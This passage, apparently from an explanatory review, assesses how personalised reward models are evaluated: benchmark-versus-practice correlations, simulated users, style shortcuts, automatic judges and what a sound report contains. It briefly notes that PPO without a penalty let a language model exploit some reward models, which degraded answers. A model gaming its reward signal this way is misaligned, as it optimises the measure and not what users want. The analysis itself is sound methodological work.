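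| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The best reward model also scored highest on the benchmark, but the model that came second in both practical tests scored lowest, barely above chance. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and practical results (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For an earlier set of personalised pairs taken from PRISM, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14.

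Ma and colleagues compared only six reward models, far too few to support their claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in use. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The team points out that each model's accuracy is precise to about 3 points in each field, but that doesn't make up for the small number of models. They also ran the PPO test without the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, so it partly measures how easily a language model can exploit each reward model. Training with two of the six reward models made the language model's answers worse.

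### Steady users, telltale style and automatic judges

Simulated users never contradict themselves, so a few of their comparisons are more informative than the same number from a person. If someone errs on 10% of their choices, ten comparisons will contain at least one mistake 65% of the time, and a method that fits all ten will then learn something false. Results with simulated users therefore probably understate how much data a method needs for real people.

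Style can also reveal the preferred answer, as in the simulated Domain-Specific Preference set of 2023. Ma and colleagues tested their benchmark for this with simple classifiers that used only style, one based on the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" and another on features such as length and punctuation. They identified the preferred answer in 61% to 65% of pairs. The team counts this as ruling out a shortcut, but these scores are about halfway between guessing and the best score. Their second test is more reassuring. After another language model had reworded all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the models' accuracy can't have depended much on the exact wording.

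Automatic judges are a third weakness. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) collected 1,101 human judgments of personalised answers. People found the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language models acting as judges widely rated it as better. The models also considered 20% to 40% more facts about a user relevant to a request than people did. A language model that plays both the user and the judge may therefore reward an answer for mentioning the user's hobbies when the real user would prefer it didn't. Reward models trained on the human ratings correlated with them only modestly, so they can't easily replace human raters.

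Dong and colleagues reply by citing Balog and Zhai, who argue that an imperfect simulation of users can still give insight and help researchers develop better algorithms. On this view, the size of a gain in simulation means little, but the ranking of the methods may hold for real people.

Their own results partly support this. The joint model performed best on both simulated datasets and with the real Reddit annotators. But separate reward models, which came second in both simulations, did worse than the pooled model on Reddit.

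The ranking of methods is less stable across papers. In Dong and colleagues' test, GPO beat the pooled model by 9 to 11 points for new simulated users. Wang and colleagues ran GPO on another version of PersonalLLM, with four pairs per user and much smaller models, and it scored 50%, no better than guessing. In *One Adapts to Any*, which used real people's choices, GPO and an ordinary reward model both scored 64.2% for new PRISM users, and GPO led by less than half a point on the Reddit data. Simulations are useful for discarding methods that fail even when users are perfectly consistent, and for choosing which methods to test with people.

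### What a sound report would contain

A developer who wants to know whether a personalised reward model is safe to use and worth the trouble would need the following from a paper:

- Accuracy on general pairs and on the user's own pairs, each before and after adaptation and from the same starting model. The general score should come from more than one dataset, since in one of the 2023 runs accuracy fell by 58 points on one general test and by only two on another.
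- A curve of both scores over the number of comparisons, from about five to a few hundred, with the unadapted model alongside. It would show how many comparisons a user must make before adaptation pays off, and whether the general score keeps falling after that.
- Results for each user, with the number of test pairs behind them and the share of users for whom adaptation made things worse.
- A safety test of the adapted models themselves, including those of users far from the majority. Harmful requests and harmless ones need separate scores.
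- A control in which each user gets a model adapted to somebody else. If that works equally well, the gain isn't personal.

Dong and colleagues' study has most of these parts, but in separate experiments. It includes a curve for new users, but reports RewardBench scores only for models of users already in the datasets. It therefore doesn't show how adapting to 30 comparisons affects a reward model's judgment of dangerous requests, which is the situation a developer would face with a new user.
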